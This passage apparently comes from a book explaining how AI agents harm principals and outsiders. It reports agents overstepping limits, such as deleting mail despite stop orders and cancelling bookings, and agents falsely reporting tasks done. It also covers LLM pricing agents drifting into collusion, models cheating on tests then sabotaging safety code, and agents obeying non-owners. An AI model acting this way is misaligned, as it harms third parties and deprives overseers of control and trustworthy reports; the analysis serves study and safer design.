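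The violation looked the same as in the autumn, but the cause was different. The car had stopped correctly and asked for help, then acted on a wrong answer from a human. Correcting the priority-vehicle rule could not have prevented this mistake. Five human drivers also passed the bus.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the remedy was adequate, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Claims Journal reports that most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo said it had finished installing the fix. The January figures showed only a few violations after the update, so either many more followed or NHTSA is counting a different set of incidents. Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. That is encouraging, but violations can go uncited, as the first one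 Waymo identified did.

Waymo also says that its cars are safer around school buses than human drivers. It notes that human drivers in Austin used to commit more than 10,000 such violations a year, a number that the school district says it has reduced. The claim may well be true, but people drive far more cars there, so a fair comparison would need the current number of violations per stopped bus encountered by each group. The school district had asked Waymo to stop operating while children were travelling to and from school, but the company refused, CBS News reports. As a third party, the district could not change what the cars did, even with cameras on its buses and a precise request.

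In the only injury to a child reported in these accounts, which didn't involve a bus, a Waymo car hit a girl who ran out from behind a double-parked vehicle near her school in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026. Her injuries were minor. Waymo says the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting her, and that an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph, according to its own model. NHTSA is examining whether the car's intended behavior near a school was cautious enough, which can't be determined by comparing braking times.

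### How two sellers can keep prices up without an agreement

A pricing program usually has one objective, its seller's profit, so customers' savings are an omitted attribute, like those in the earlier recommender example. Competition normally protects customers anyway, because a seller that charges too much loses business to a rival. But two programs, each optimizing for its own seller's profit, may learn to stop undercutting each other. Economists call this algorithmic collusion, even when no human agreed to it or planned it.

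Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello demonstrated the possibility in 2020, in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, reused their simulated market. Two sellers offer similar products that each cost 1 to supply. If their prices are p₁ and p₂, the first one's sales in each round are

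100 × e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) ÷ [e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1]

The last 1 stands for customers who buy nothing. A lower price attracts customers from the rival and from this group. The formula gives these approximate results:

| Prices | First seller's profit | Second seller's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge 1.47 (competitive) | 22 | 22 |
| Both charge 1.92 (what a monopolist would charge) | 34 | 34 |
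| First charges 1.66, second charges 1.92 | 41 | 20 |

At the competitive price of 1.47, neither seller can gain by changing its price alone. At 1.92, either could gain about 7 in one round by undercutting the other. But if the rival cuts its price in response and both return to the competitive level, each earns about 12 less per round than at 1.92, so a single round of retaliation outweighs the gain. At 1.92, customers pay 31% more than the competitive price, and total sales fall from 94 units to 73.

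Calvano and colleagues' programs used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. A Q-learning program keeps a table with a score for each price in each situation, such as each combination of recent prices. It tries prices partly at random and raises or lowers their scores according to the profit that follows, including profit in later rounds. If the rival tends to respond to price cuts with low prices, the scores for cutting prices fall. The two programs settled on prices above the competitive level, using strategies that resembled punishment, although nobody had instructed them to punish. When one program cut its price, the other responded with lower prices, then gradually raised them again over several rounds.

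### What happened when language models set the prices

Fish and colleagues replaced the Q-learning programs with GPT-4, an OpenAI model released in 2023. Two agents each set a price in 300 successive rounds. Before each decision, an agent received its costs, up to 100 rounds of past prices and results, and notes it had written for itself in the previous round. The agents could communicate only through their prices, and their instructions did not mention that the competitor was a computer.

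Both versions of the standing instructions made long-run profit the top priority and told the agent to explore different strategies. The first repeated the emphasis on profit, adding that "you should not take actions which undermine profitability". The second mentioned risky or aggressive options and noted that pricing below a competitor usually leads to more sales.

The researchers ran each version 21 times. Both produced prices above the competitive level, but the first produced much higher ones, sometimes higher than a monopolist would choose. Profits under the first version were close to the maximum that two sellers could earn together. A shop owner could easily have written either version without thinking about competitors.

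The difference did not depend on the second version's extra information, since agents with the first version also answered correctly when researchers asked whether a lower price would sell more. The wording apparently changed what the models emphasised. In their notes, agents with the first version wrote more about maintaining prices and reacting to the competitor, while those with the second wrote more about undercutting and exploring.

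Some of the notes mentioned fear of a price war, and Fish and colleagues tested whether this fear affected prices. They reset the simulation to an early round and replaced an agent's plan with a sentence such as one advising against drastic price drops. When the simulation continued, the agent set substantially higher prices. This is good evidence that such a note can raise prices. It is weaker evidence that fear of price wars explains most of the original effect, because only 239 of about 88,000 sentences in the agents' plans used the phrase "price war" or "pricing war", although an agent can avoid a price war without naming it.

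Such notes are learned routines, so an agent may go on following advice against undercutting that its owner never gave.

### Do the simulations describe real markets?

Critics of the Q-learning studies objected that the programs needed a long and costly training period, during which a real shop would be setting bad prices, and that competitors could exploit the programs afterwards. The results also depended on the programs' design. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2023) found that telling Q-learning programs that higher prices reduce sales could change the outcome substantially.

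Language models avoid the first objection because they are trained before they start setting prices. Fish and colleagues found the same pattern when they added random noise, made demand for the two products unequal, or paired different kinds of pricing program. In the August 2026 version of their paper, they report that it also holds for GPT-5.2, a much newer model. With only the result from a 2023 model, the pattern might have been a weakness that later models did not share.

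But these experiments are simulations. In the main one, two sellers face customers who follow a fixed formula, and no third seller can enter the market when prices rise. Real sellers also watch the results, change their instructions and overrule the software. The experiments show that harmless-looking instructions can lead to high prices, but not how often this happens.

The best-known evidence from a real market concerns German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. A 2024 study by Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu found that margins rose after stations adopted the software, but only at stations with local competitors. In markets with two stations, margins rose only if both adopted it. This pattern suggests that the software weakened competition, because better demand prediction alone should also have raised margins at stations without competitors. Those programs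 predate today's language models, so the study doesn't show how a language model would set prices.

There is less evidence on newer software. Fish and colleagues cite work by Adams, Fang, Liu and Wang (2026), who found that markups, the gap between price and cost, grew faster at firms using AI pricing. Firms that adopt such tools may differ from other firms in many ways, so this alone doesn't show that the tools raised prices. Airlines including Delta and Virgin Atlantic have recently adopted generative AI for pricing, as has Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu.

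Research has also looked beyond price increases by two sellers. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which firms run by language models with lasting memory divided a market's products among themselves without communicating directly. It also describes a 2026 study by Affonso in which an online platform and its sellers independently learned to exploit the biases of customers' shopping agents. Customers could therefore lose money even when their own agents were looking for a good deal.

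Some or all of this harm may be intended, since sellers want high profits and human managers also avoid price wars. Han, Huffman and Liu (2024), whom Fish and colleagues discuss, found that managers with stronger cognitive skills favored keeping prices high. A seller who asks for profit and unknowingly gets something like a cartel has caused unintended harm, but a seller who discovers why profits are so high and leaves the software running has moved towards misuse, like the gym member who keeps using a booking trick.

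### One injury and many small losses

The Cruise investigators could trace a single decision to within a fraction of a second, using camera images, wheel speeds and a record of which manoeuvre the software chose. They could also say what the car should have done instead. The injured woman could tell that the car had hurt her without a statistical study.

A customer who pays 1.92 has no comparable evidence. The receipt doesn't include the price that competition would have produced, and each price may look like an ordinary response to a nearby shop's price. Fish and colleagues could calculate the competitive price because they knew the demand formula. The economists studying German petrol stations had to compare many stations over time. They had no list of which stations used the software, so they inferred it from sudden changes in how stations set their prices.

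The school-bus violations fall in between. Most injured no one, and a driver or parent who saw one might have thought it was an isolated mistake. Cameras on the buses made it possible to count the violations, and the count led investigators to look for a common cause. But the count included both violations caused by a faulty rule and at least one caused by a remote worker's wrong answer.

The remedies also differ. Cruise could change the software so that the car stayed still after a collision like this one. In the pricing simulations, no single price was the mistake. A regulator could ban the sentence about undermining profitability, but customers paid more than the competitive price even without that sentence in the instructions.

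## How instructions and learned habits drift from their intended scope

Waymo's rule about not holding up buses worked as intended until an update to other software changed when the rule applied. This is an example of drift, a growing gap between the behavior an instruction or habit produces and the scope its author intended. The Philadelphia and AI Village instructions, by contrast, had gaps from the start. An agent that drifts may have behaved well for weeks beforehand, so its operator has some reason to trust it.

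Drift can happen in at least five ways:

- The software loses an instruction when it shortens a long history.
- The instruction stays in the text but has less influence on what the model does.
- The agent saves a note or procedure and applies it too widely.
- A tendency from training carries over to situations unlike the training cases.
- The instruction stays the same while the world, the tools or the other agents change.

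### When a summary leaves out the rule

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, which engineers call its context window. On a long task the record of messages and results outgrows this window, so the harness has to shorten it. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, describe the usual method, known as compaction:

1. The harness tracks the length of the record and steps in when the window is nearly full, typically at 90 to 95%.
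2. It asks the model to summarise the work so far.
3. It discards the old record and puts the summary in its place.
4. The agent carries on from the summary.

An instruction that appeared only in the old record survives if the summary repeats it, and otherwise disappears.

In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent apparently began deleting email from the inbox of Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, without her approval. She had asked it to go through the inbox and suggest what to delete. Her instructions, which Willison reproduces, included "don't action until I tell you to." This had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction of the agent's context, which she said lost the instruction. The agent kept deleting despite three orders to stop, and she had to run to the computer hosting it to shut it down.

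Yue called it a "rookie mistake", according to 404 Media's *Meta Director of AI Safety Allows AI Agent to Accidentally Delete Her*. The compaction explanation is her own, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026), and may be incomplete. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that she had already removed every "be proactive" instruction she could find but was unsure whether she had missed one. A lost instruction could explain why the agent began deleting, but not why it ignored later orders.

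The loss fell mainly on Yue, who had chosen to run the agent and could stop it. Suppose she had instead asked it to draft replies to job applicants and send nothing until she had read them. A summary that mentioned the drafts but left out this condition could have led the agent to send them all. The applicants could not have stopped it, and Yue could not have taken back any rejections it sent.

Something similar has happened, though perhaps for a different reason. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* relays a Bloomberg report about Chris Boyd, a software engineer who gave an OpenClaw agent access to his messages, after which it sent more than 500 unsolicited messages to his contacts. The article does not give a cause.

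### Why prohibitions disappear before goals

Compaction drops prohibitions more often than instructions about what to build. Salle and colleagues took 44 real programming sessions and used a language model to list the 269 requirements that users had set before a compaction. The next summary kept 81% of them, but lost 6.2% of the requirements about what to build and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. They attribute this to the summarizing model favoring what it needs to continue the task, which it can do without the prohibitions. An agent can also recover its goal by rereading its own half-finished files, which seldom mention what the user told it not to touch.

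Repeated compaction makes this worse because each summary draws on the one before. If every summary lost prohibitions at that 36.8% rate, only about 10% would survive five rounds. On a programming test with three rules against cheating, the first summary omitted an average of 0.92 rules and the tenth omitted 1.93, despite explicit instructions from the harness to keep constraints. *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory* (2026) reports a similar decline for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which retained 53% of safety rules after one round and 10% after five.

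Estimates of how many constraints are lost in summaries vary widely. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test in which summaries kept 17% of users' constraints. Salle and colleagues note that this test mostly used open-weight models and artificially shortened their histories. Results also differed among the three models they tested themselves. Out of three rules, Claude Opus 4.6 dropped about 0.5 per compaction on average, and GPT-5.3-Codex dropped 2.73.

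When compaction replaces an agent's earlier context with a summary that leaves out a rule, the agent may go on to break that rule. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) gave seven models a policy, such as never emailing anyone outside the company, and later made a request that would violate it. No model broke the policy while it was in context. After compaction, the models broke it in 30% of runs. The rate was 38% when the summary had dropped the policy and zero when the summary had kept it. Copying the policy back in after each compaction returned violations to zero.

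Chen's summaries were deliberately very short, and longer ones caused fewer violations. In a smaller test, compaction caused no extra violations when the policy was in a system message that the harness preserved, but it raised the violation rate by 50 percentage points when the policy was in an ordinary user message. Yue's condition was also in an ordinary message.

*The Missing Boundary* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of shortening text from the effect of omitting limits. Simulated agents did office work that they could always finish in a permitted way, but sometimes a forbidden shortcut was also available, such as deleting mail or cancelling a meeting. Agents never took the shortcut when a summary preserved the limits, but took it in 87% of runs when the researchers removed the limits from the summary. The high rate suggests that these models rarely worked out the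 limits for themselves.

None of these experiments harmed a real outsider, and most of Chen's policies protected the company. Compaction did not increase disclosures of a customer's social security number, presumably because safety training already discourages them. Outsiders are more exposed when their protection depends on a local detail that no model could have learned in training, such as one tenant's request not to be phoned at work.

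Nor does a lost rule explain every violation. In Salle and colleagues' programming test, agents that cheated had started before the first compaction.

### When the rule is still there but matters less

An instruction can also lose its influence while it is still in the model's context. In Anthropic's replays of the Mythos 5 break-in, for example, a reminder's effect faded within three turns. Researchers who have studied the same problem over longer tasks call it goal drift.

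Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put agents in charge of a simulated investment fund. The system prompt set one goal, either maximising profit or minimising carbon emissions, and each stock suited only one of them. The agents then received emails and news stories with arguments for the other goal, but no instruction to switch to it. The drift score was the drop in the share of the budget invested in stocks that suited the assigned goal, compared with a run without these messages. An agent whose share fell from 80% to 60% would score 0.2.

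The team ran each set-up with 20 random seeds on four models from 2024. With a plain instruction to maximise profit, the models scored between 0.51 and 0.93. An instruction that called profit the "one and only goal" reduced drift considerably.

In a harder version, agents had to pursue one goal temporarily and then switch to the other. The longer the temporary phase lasted, the more they drifted. They failed to sell the old stocks more often than they bought new ones of the wrong kind. Drift mostly fell when the researchers replaced the temporary phase with meaningless filler of the same length, but rose when they instead filled the history with nonsense replies that appeared to come from the agent. This suggests that drift comes more from models continuing the pattern of their own earlier actions than from distance from the instruction, although most of the correlations behind this conclusion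 were not statistically significant.

Newer models drift much less. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the pressure test with an emphatic prompt and found almost no drift over 30 steps in any model except GPT-4o mini, the oldest. Agents still fail on very long tasks. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) describes Vending-Bench, in which agents run a simulated vending-machine business, with records that can exceed 20 million tokens (chunks of text). Every model had some runs in which it got stuck in a loop and rarely recovered. These failures were not clearly linked to the context window filling up, so better summaries alone would probably not prevent them.

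### Departures that protect outsiders

An agent that departs from its instructions can make other people safer. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026) found many such departures. The agents carried out 12 programming requests in a row under a rule in a configuration file, working in code that contained comments against the rule. One rule told agents working on payment software to skip a security check for speed. GPT-5 mini followed it at first but was breaking it every time by the ninth request, which would probably have benefited real customers.

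Grok Code Fast 1 had a rule to anonymise people's records, but the comments contained complaints that this made predictions less accurate. In some runs, it exported the full records and told the user it had done so. This was a test, but in a real company the same drift would hurt the people in the records, who had no part in the conversation.

An agent can harm people even when it follows its instructions. Menon and colleagues also simulated an emergency room in which the agent was instructed to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones. Messages from the administration and deaths in the queue put pressure on it to treat the sickest first. Most of the newer models kept to the insurance rule. This is a good result on a drift test, even though it would be terrible for an uninsured patient in critical condition.

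### When an agent generalises from its own notes

Many agents save lessons from earlier work, and these learned routines can spread well beyond the situation that produced them. It takes four steps:

1. The agent does something, and the result looks like a success.
2. It saves a short note or a reusable program.
3. The note leaves out the circumstances that made the action appropriate.
4. A later task looks similar enough for the software to retrieve the note, and the agent follows it.

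In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) coined the term "misevolution" for this sort of failure in self-improvement. In one experiment, a customer-service agent handled 100 rounds of simulated conversations and stored its experiences. Every ten rounds, the researchers gave it the same ten test requests. Its behavior was stable until round 60, when it abruptly got much worse. The researchers found in the logs that the agent had recently granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, after which it treated refunds as a way to earn good ratings.

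The business would have paid for those refunds, so this is harm to a principal. The study also gives an example of harm to outsiders. An agent wrote a program to remove personal details from customer data and later reused it on medical records. The program removed names and phone numbers but left ages and postal codes, which can be enough to identify a patient. The program itself worked correctly, but the medical records required stricter privacy protection than the customer data.

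Shao and colleagues also tested seven models on 40 cases with handwritten memories of past successes. Several leading models followed the memories against the interests of users or other people in more than 60% of cases, but none did without the memories. Telling the models to treat memories as references instead of rules reduced the average rate from 71.8% to 51.4%. The cases were built to tempt the models, so the comparison with no memory is more informative than the rates.

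In the study, a programming agent refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code before it accumulated strategies from ordinary software repairs, and 54.4% afterward. This drop makes misuse easier and could lead to harm to outsiders, but someone would first have to ask for the harmful code.

Some agents change their workflow or retrain themselves, as well as updating their notes. Shao and colleagues let one system redesign its own workflow to improve its programming scores. It settled on the seemingly harmless method of producing three answers and combining them. The combining step tended to favor the most detailed answer, even when the detail was malicious, and refusals of harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. Other models trained themselves on tasks they had generated, and their safety scores declined gradually, whereas the refund habit had taken hold after a single incident.

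The more recent paper *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes "authority collapse", in which software merges many memories into fewer and keeps a claim but drops the limits on its use. For example, "The manager approved a discount for this order" might become "discounts are approved". Authority collapse occurred in 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model. Labelling each memory with how much authority it carried eliminated the resulting unauthorised actions.

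### When training teaches a nearby goal

A learned policy can have the wrong scope before anyone gives the agent an instruction. Suppose a developer trains an agent to free up time in calendars, and every meeting in the training exercises belongs to the user. A policy of moving only the user's meetings earns the same reward as a policy of moving any meeting that is in the way. In an office with shared calendars, the agent may skilfully move other people's meetings too.

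Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (2024) defines it as a case where an agent earns a high reward in training and a low one in a new environment, where it still acts capably but appears to pursue a different goal. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) distinguishes this from ordinary incompetence. An agent that garbled the calendar would need more skill, but the agent in the example would only use it to move other people's meetings faster.

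*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) demonstrated the effect in game-playing agents. The agents trained on a large, varied set of levels but still pursued the wrong goal when the researchers slightly modified the games. More varied training helped because it included cases where the intended goal and its substitute required different actions.

Such cases must also carry enough weight in training. If 1 exercise in 1,000 contains a colleague's meeting, an agent that moves everything still gets 99.9% of the available reward, and training may well stop there. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studies an alternative that concentrates on the exercises where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. The agent earns nothing in the exercise with the colleague's meeting, so training focuses on that exercise however rare it is. In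 small grid worlds, methods based on this idea resisted misgeneralisation better than ordinary training, though not perfectly. They can't help if no exercise contains a colleague's meeting.

In an Anthropic experiment from November 2025, a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks also sabotaged safety-related code. This spread is related to the calendar agent's but not quite the same, because the calendar agent behaved well in training and the cheating model did not. The experiment is evidence that bad habits spread, but only indirectly that they harm outsiders, because the sabotage targeted the developer's own safeguards.

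A closer match is the habit Anthropic found in Mythos 5's training of excusing reckless acts on the grounds that a website was only a mock-up. Anthropic has not shown that this habit caused the break-ins.

### When the surroundings change

An instruction can exceed its intended scope when circumstances change, even if the instruction and the agent stay the same. For example, an operator might tell an agent to send a weekly sales report to the team's mailing list. Months later, a colleague adds two clients to the list so they can receive meeting invitations. The agent keeps sending the report to the list, and each client now receives the other's prices.

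Saved facts go out of date in the same way. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a test in which, after earlier facts had reversed, agents that only added to their memories did worse than agents with no memory. Removing the contradicted entries kept them accurate. The test measured accuracy, not harm to third parties, but an agent relying on an outdated memory could send a patient's letter to an old address.

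Agents often take over work from other agents, and they can pick up drift when they do. Menon and colleagues had GPT-4o mini run the investment fund for 30 steps, chose a run in which it had drifted, and gave the record to newer models to continue for 10 more. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had been steady on their own, adopted the drift even though the correct goal was still in the system prompt. Across all the investment tests, only GPT-5.1 consistently recovered. Most models recovered easily in the emergency-room version, possibly because sorting a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio.

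An operator who tests each agent separately would miss this. The handover harmed no one in the simulation, but if the first agent had started contacting people it shouldn't, its successor might well have continued.

### How to measure drift

To measure drift, an operator needs a record of what the instruction's author meant, preferably from the day it was written. The author can write test cases that each list the acceptable actions and the people a wrong action would harm. The operator then reruns the same cases at intervals, using simulated tools so that the test doesn't cancel a real booking.

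The replay has to use the agent with its current notes, summaries and software. A fresh copy would probably pass because it lacks the material that caused the drift.

Suppose a landlord uses an AI agent to arrange repairs. Her written instructions let it give a tenant's phone number to a contractor only if the tenant agrees. She prepares 20 cases and runs each five times, for a total of 100 runs per check.

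| | At the start | After one month | After two months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that depart from her written intent | 2 | 3 | 14 |
| Runs that would also harm a tenant | 1 | 1 | 10 |

The change from 2% to 3% could easily be chance. After two months, drift is 14% − 2% = 12 percentage points, and the rate of harm to tenants has risen by 9 points. The second row measures harm separately because departing from instructions is not the same as harming people, as the payment software and emergency room examples showed.

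An overall failure rate can also hide cases that the agent fails every time. Suppose all ten harmful runs come from two cases in which the agent gives out a tenant's phone number without asking. It now fails both cases every time, though its overall failure rate is only 14%. She finds that the agent saved a note after one grateful message, saying that "tenants like contractors to ring them directly". When she deletes the note and reruns the two cases, the failures stop.

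Changing one thing at a time can distinguish the other causes as well:

| Change before replaying | Likely cause if the failure stops |
|---|---|
| Restore the original instruction to the summary | Compaction removed it |
| Keep the instruction but cut the history after it | The instruction had lost influence |
| Delete saved notes and programs | The agent applied a stored habit too widely |
| Restore the earlier tools, data or partner agents | The surroundings changed |

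If a fresh agent with complete instructions still fails in the original surroundings, the learned policy or the wording of the instructions is probably at fault. Chen tested one model with a summary that omitted the policy and with the same summary after the policy was restored. Violations occurred in 60% of runs without the policy and in none with it.

A small set of cases will usually miss rare problems. If drift affects 1 in 50 of the situations an agent meets, ten cases chosen at random have only an 18% chance of including one, while a hundred have an 87% chance. Shao and colleagues' ten requests were enough because the refund habit affected so many conversations.

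The written intent can go out of date too. If the landlord's tenants have since agreed in writing to direct calls, the agent's new behavior is an improvement, and she should correct the test. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) notes that evaluators still have no standard criterion for telling drift from acceptable adaptation. A dated record of each change the author approves would settle many cases, but not those the author never considered.

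Drift is harder to catch as it happens than in a replay. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that drift builds up gradually from actions that each look plausible. For example, a supervisor who saw only the step of giving a plumber a phone number would have no reason to object, because it looks like good service.

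## Duties to outsiders and limits on what an agent can do

An operator's instructions can have gaps, lose influence over the agent, or be left out of a summary. Developers therefore also write general rules of conduct and train their models to follow them, so that an agent has some limits even when its operator has set none. Software around the model can enforce other limits whatever the model outputs, and the organisations that agents contact can set their own.

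### Rules that developers write

OpenAI's published Model Spec describes how it wants its models to behave. On 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the document around five values: being faithful to what people intend, minimising harm, being honest and open, supporting people's own choices, and acting with care. OpenAI concedes that its current models don't yet fully reflect the new version, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*.

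The main limit on agents is an agreed *scope of autonomy*. In the 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, this scope covers the sub-goals an agent may pursue, the side effects it may cause (such as spending money or using data) and the points at which it must pause for approval. The agent has to stay inside the scope even if leaving it would serve the user. Each scope has a time limit, after which the agent stops until someone confirms a new one. Hacking, deception and acquiring resources require explicit authorisation.

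The new version keeps this approach, judging by the examples in Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*. Before booking a business trip to London, the model proposes a budget of $4,000 and a deadline of 24 hours, and it may not exceed either. In another example, a user wants a $150 airline fee cancelled by any means, but the airline makes exceptions only for bereaved passengers. The model may not invent a death in the family. It should admit that it failed and ask whether the user will pay. This rule limits how far the model may persist and protects the airline from being lied to. In a third example, the user's friend Leo has recently stopped drinking. To protect him, the model plans a birthday outing for him without alcohol and leaves the reason out of the invitation.

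The rules on side effects matter most to outsiders. The 2025 edition required agents to minimise side effects, especially irreversible ones, and to prefer methods that cause little disruption "to the user, as well as non-users". It recommended making backups, doing trial runs, and archiving old emails instead of deleting them.

In the 2026 version, OpenAI added clearer guidance on authorisation but lowered the authority level of its principle on controlling side effects, as Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports. The principle used to be a "root" rule, which nobody outside OpenAI can override. It is now a "user-level" rule, which a user can explicitly override.

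Letting users waive the protection against side effects makes sense when the side effects fall on the user, who may not mind losing some old files. It is harder to justify when they fall on a stranger, because the user can then waive a protection that someone else needs. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger thezvi regrets the change but relays an assessment by Claude Opus that it makes no functional difference, given that users were already agreeing to acceptable side effects as part of the scope. The rules against breaking the law or exposing private information are still at root level, and the override must be explicit. Andrew Bird never mentioned other members' bookings when he asked about the gym's waiting list, so the default would still have protected them.

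One part of the side-effects rule stayed at root level. Unless explicitly instructed otherwise, the model must treat the effects of its actions as real, even if the task looks like a simulation or a test. A model that followed this rule would not have excused a break-in by deciding the target was probably fake. But the rule was already in the 2025 edition, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face the following July. A published rule is evidence of what a developer wants, but it is only weak evidence of how the developer's models will behave.

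Anthropic's equivalent is a constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, which deals more directly with people who are not principals. Claude should keep caring about their interests and wellbeing while it works for someone else. When it negotiates for a user, for example, it should be honest and considerate towards the other side without representing that side's interests. The constitution also lists not harming or deceiving third parties on a principal's behalf among the standards of a good professional, and it holds Claude to a higher standard for actions that nobody requested. Cancelling a stranger's booking as an experiment would fail both standards, because it harms a third party and nobody asked for it.

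According to thezvi, OpenAI relies on rules of action and Anthropic on character and virtue. A rule is easier to test, since an agent either exceeded a $4,000 limit or did not. Good character, if training can produce it, would help protect people no rule covers.

### Borrowing duties from the law

People have hired agents for centuries, and courts have worked out what an agent may do when the instructions don't cover a situation. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) compares this body of law with the design of software agents. A human agent has implied authority to do whatever she reasonably understands the task to require. If her employer tells her to send a document overnight for up to $100, she may pick a $95 courier over a $75 one that she considers less reliable. If she spends $150, she may have to pay the extra $50 herself.

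A program has no money to lose and no fear of a lawsuit, so this last part does not apply to it. Riedl and Desai also argue that computer scientists have neglected loyalty to the principal and the position of third parties, both of which are central to agency law. They propose that shopping agents should disclose whom they are acting for, so that a seller could decide whether to deal with that person and would know whom to hold responsible. The proposal suits third parties who do business with an agent, but it would not have helped the gym member, who never dealt with Bird's agent.

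The general law, which a principal cannot waive, gives strangers most of their protection. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that developers design agents to refuse to break a core set of laws, including much of criminal law, whoever gives the order. The agents would have legal duties but no legal rights. The paper's main worry is "AI henchmen", agents that are loyal to their principals and willing to commit crimes for them. A human accomplice might refuse out of conscience or fear of prison, and an agent needs some substitute for both.

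Requiring agents to obey the law has an advantage for bystanders. If an agent must protect "everyone's interests", somebody has to decide what those are, whereas legislatures and courts have already settled many of the questions in public, with some right of appeal. The requirement would also help prevent unintended harm, because even if a principal never thought about strangers, the agent could not, say, break into their computers.

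The law covers only some of the cases in earlier sections. Giving police a false witness statement is a crime in many places, and using a security flaw to cancel someone's booking may count as unauthorised access to a computer. The thank-you email to Rob Pike was probably lawful. High prices that two American sellers reach without any agreement are also generally lawful, so pricing programs could keep overcharging customers without breaking the law.

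Applying the law is also difficult for a model. Many offences depend on what the offender knew or intended, and courts have no settled way to apply that test to software. Two countries' laws may conflict during a task. A very cautious agent might refuse a lot of harmless work because some statute could conceivably apply. Obeying the law is also different from enforcing it on others. Claude Opus 4 tried to enforce it in tests when it reported users to the authorities, and OpenAI's 2025 edition forbids its models to act as enforcers of law or morality.

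### Agents of Chaos

All these duties assume that an agent can tell who its principal is and who else its actions affect. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption in a laboratory setting that closely resembled everyday use. The study used six OpenClaw agents, four running Kimi K2.5 and two running Claude Opus 4.6, each on its own virtual machine. The agents had email accounts, lasting memory and access to Discord, a chat service they shared with their owners and other people. They could also run any command and edit their own operating instructions.

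For two weeks, twenty AI researchers talked to the agents, sometimes as ordinary users and sometimes as attackers. Shapira and colleagues use "owner" for the person who configures and controls an agent, and "non-owner" for anyone else who talks to it. They describe eleven cases in which something went wrong:

- Agents carried out instructions from non-owners who had no authority over them.
- They disclosed sensitive information. In one case, an agent refused to give a non-owner a social security number from an email, but then forwarded the whole email with the number in it.
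- One agent shared a damaging accusation about a person with other agents.
- Another had no tool for deleting a confidential email, so it disabled its email program altogether. Nobody had properly checked whether the secret was gone.

In several cases, agents reported that they had finished a task when they had not. Such a false report can be worse for an outsider than a refusal, because someone who hears that an agent has deleted her medical details will stop asking for their deletion.

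Shapira and colleagues conclude that the agents lacked a *stakeholder model*, a working representation of who has authority over them, who else has an interest, and what they owe to each. Without one, an agent tends to serve whoever is writing most urgently or most recently. The harness contributes by presenting the words of owners and strangers to the model as text in the same document. A displayed name is a poor guide to authority, and in one of the eleven cases someone impersonated an owner.

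The conclusion is plausible, but it goes somewhat beyond the evidence. A single example in a study like this can show that a failure is possible. The study doesn't measure how often agents fail or compare agents with and without a stakeholder model. The agents resisted in five further attempts. One refused to help fake the sender of an email, and another would not edit data files directly when it was supposed to use an API. This suggests that the agents have some grasp of other people's authority, though a patchy one. Many of the failures began with deliberate manipulation, which makes them closer to hijacking than to unintended harm, and several of the losses fell on owners rather than third parties.

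An agent that can't reliably identify its owner among the people talking to it has even less information about people who never talk to it, such as the person accused in the agents' messages.

### Limits outside the model

The researchers had deliberately left the agents' tools unrestricted. Most operators can do better by following the principle of *least privilege*, which means giving a program only the access its job requires. When OpenClaw runs on a personal computer, it can by default reach all the files, passwords and services there. When it runs on a separate machine, its owner can give it a credential that only allows it to read the owner's calendar. If the model then tries to cancel a colleague's meeting, the calendar service will reject the request.

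A network allowlist does the same for websites, since the agent can connect only to the addresses on the list. A rule engine goes further and checks each action before it happens. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes a system in which the model only proposes actions, and a separate program decides which of them to carry out, then records the decision. Jin and colleagues, who work at research bodies connected with China's Ministry of Public Security, offer no formal guarantee of safety.

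In a hypothetical case, a charity's agent is supposed to book a stall at a town fair through the council's website. The charity's operator has allowed the agent to submit one application, in the charity's name, and has set the rule engine to block everything that no rule covers.

1. The model produces a proposal to submit the form. Nothing has left the computer yet.
2. The harness converts the proposal into a record of the tool, the web address and the contents of each field.
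3. The network check finds the council's address on the allowlist.
4. The rule engine confirms that this is the application form, that the applicant is the charity and that the agent has not applied before.
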